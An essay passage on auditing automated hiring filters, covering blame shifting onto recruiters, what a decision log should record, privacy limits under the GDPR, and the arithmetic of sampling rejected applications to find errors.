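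In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She compared this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators took much of the blame although they had limited control over the automation.

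The hiring cases provide little evidence that recruiters become crumple zones in Elish's sense, though a recruiter whose account rejected 540 people with one click could easily become one. The EEOC pursued the companies behind iTutorGroup, and Mobley sued a software vendor. One likely reason is that American employment discrimination law mainly targets employers, who also have more money than recruiters. Elish's idea may better fit internal discipline, which outsiders rarely see, and it describes well the attention paid to Knight Capital's technician.

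Reviewers should still bear some responsibility, because some are careless, but people should answer only for what they control. A recruiter can fairly answer for a file she had ten minutes to read, but her manager should answer for a workload that left her ten seconds. Naming a reviewer, as IAPP's article on evidence recommends, makes it clear who can act but also makes that person easy to blame. A record of her workload and what she saw on the screen would protect her.

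### What to record about one application

A useful log entry lets someone who was not there reconstruct the decision. The table shows an invented entry for a woman with a foreign degree who applied to be a payroll officer.

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2, installed on 28 February | Whether an update changed the result |
| Settings | Degree worth 15 points; employment gaps ignored | Which rules the employer chose |
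| Inputs | Degree: "none"; experience: six years; link to the original CV | Whether the software read the CV correctly |
| Score and threshold | 58, with 60 needed to pass | How close the decision was |
| What the recruiter saw | Score, the label "low" and rank 412 of 600; CV not opened | Whether she could have noticed the error |
| Action | Rejected on 5 March at 14:20, together with 311 others | Whether she considered this applicant individually |
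| Reason | "No degree", chosen from a menu | Whether her reason was independent of the software's |

The applicant's CV lists a degree from the University of Lagos, but the software failed to recognise it and left 15 points off her score. With those points she would have scored 73 and passed easily. The recruiter never opened the CV, so her stated reason repeated the software's mistake, although it looks like a second opinion. If the log held only the score and the rejection, an investigator would think that the candidate was weak and that the recruiter had agreed with the software.

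When recruiters reject an applicant, they should record which requirement the applicant didn't meet. A menu option such as "not a good fit" is useless, and a reason written weeks later may be a guess at what the recruiter was thinking. For bulk rejections, the log should record that nobody read the file.

The employer or the vendor must also keep the old model, so that somebody can run version 4.2 again with the degree filled in.

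### Privacy

A complete hiring log holds a lot of sensitive information, mostly about people who never worked for the company. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. This conflicts with keeping everything in case of a dispute. An employer can reduce the conflict by replacing names with codes, storing CVs separately from the log, restricting who may link the two, and setting a deletion date that allows for the time complaints usually take.

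Testing for bias requires data that an employer would otherwise avoid using, such as ethnicity or disability. The EU's 2026 amendments extended a legal basis for using such data to employers that use high-risk systems. This legal basis applies only in exceptional cases where the data is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias.

A log of minutes per file also records how recruiters work, which affects their privacy. If managers announce a target of three minutes per file, recruiters can meet it by leaving files open while they answer emails. Employers would do better to use reading times to spot impossible workloads, and to use planted errors to judge the quality of review.

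### Sampling 18,000 files

Suppose an employer receives 18,000 applications, as Services Australia did, and its filter rejects 15,000 of them. At ten minutes per file, one reviewer would need 3,000 hours, or about 80 working weeks, to read all 18,000. Few employers would do this, and it would defeat the purpose of the software.

A random sample of the rejected files is much cheaper. If 2% of rejections are wrong, the smallest sample with a 95% chance of including at least one of them is

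n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3,

which rounds up to 149 files, or about 25 hours of reading. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong rejection she sees. If she recognises only half, the share of files in which she will find an error falls to 1%, and she needs 299 files and about 50 hours.

Having a second person read every file is a less efficient way to find at least one error than having a single reviewer read more files. If two reviewers each independently recognise half of the errors, together they recognise 75%, and 199 files are enough. But each file is then read twice, which takes about 66 hours in total. Double reading does help the employer estimate how many errors each reviewer misses, by comparing where they disagree.

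The reviewer will also raise false alarms. If she objects to 3% of the correct rejections, a sample of 299 produces about nine false alarms and three real errors. A colleague should read those dozen files, without knowing her opinion, before anyone blames the software.

Many applicants may have been wrongly rejected even if a reviewer finds no errors in a sample. If a reviewer who recognises half of all errors finds none in 299 files, the employer can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of the rejections are wrong, but 2% of 15,000 rejections is 300 people. The sample can also miss a fault that affects a small group. If applicants with foreign degrees make up 3% of those rejected, the sample will include only about nine of them, so an employer with reason to worry about a group should sample it separately.

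Finding three errors in the sample still leaves nearly 300 wrong rejections elsewhere, but the log can help to find them. Suppose all three applicants had foreign degrees that the software recorded as "none". The employer searches for rejected applicants with "none" in the degree field and "university" in the CV, and finds 420. Reading their files takes 70 hours, which brings the total to about 120 hours instead of 3,000. If the three errors had nothing in common, this search would not work, and the employer would have to read more files or stop using the filter.

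### Logs that nobody reads

Audit logs help only if someone is assigned to review them. Knight Capital's system sent 97 emails that named the faulty function, and nobody acted on them. A hiring log is even easier to ignore, because the company can run normally for years without opening it. An employer that keeps logs for six months and reviews them once a year will delete half of them before anyone looks.

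Software can do part of the audit log review. Suppose that 500 people apply each week and the filter usually passes 30% of them. Chance alone moves that share by about two percentage points from week to week, so a fall to 20% should trigger an alert. The alert could expose a bad update or a mistyped threshold within days. It would not catch a fault that had been there from the start, because the usual pass rate would already reflect its effect.

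The employer needs to sample rejected files regularly, and the timing of the samples matters as much as their size. A reviewer who reads 50 rejected files a week while the jobs are open spends just over eight hours a week and reaches 299 files in six weeks. If the reviewer does the same 50 hours of reading after the employer has filled the jobs, the results may be useful only for the next round of hiring.
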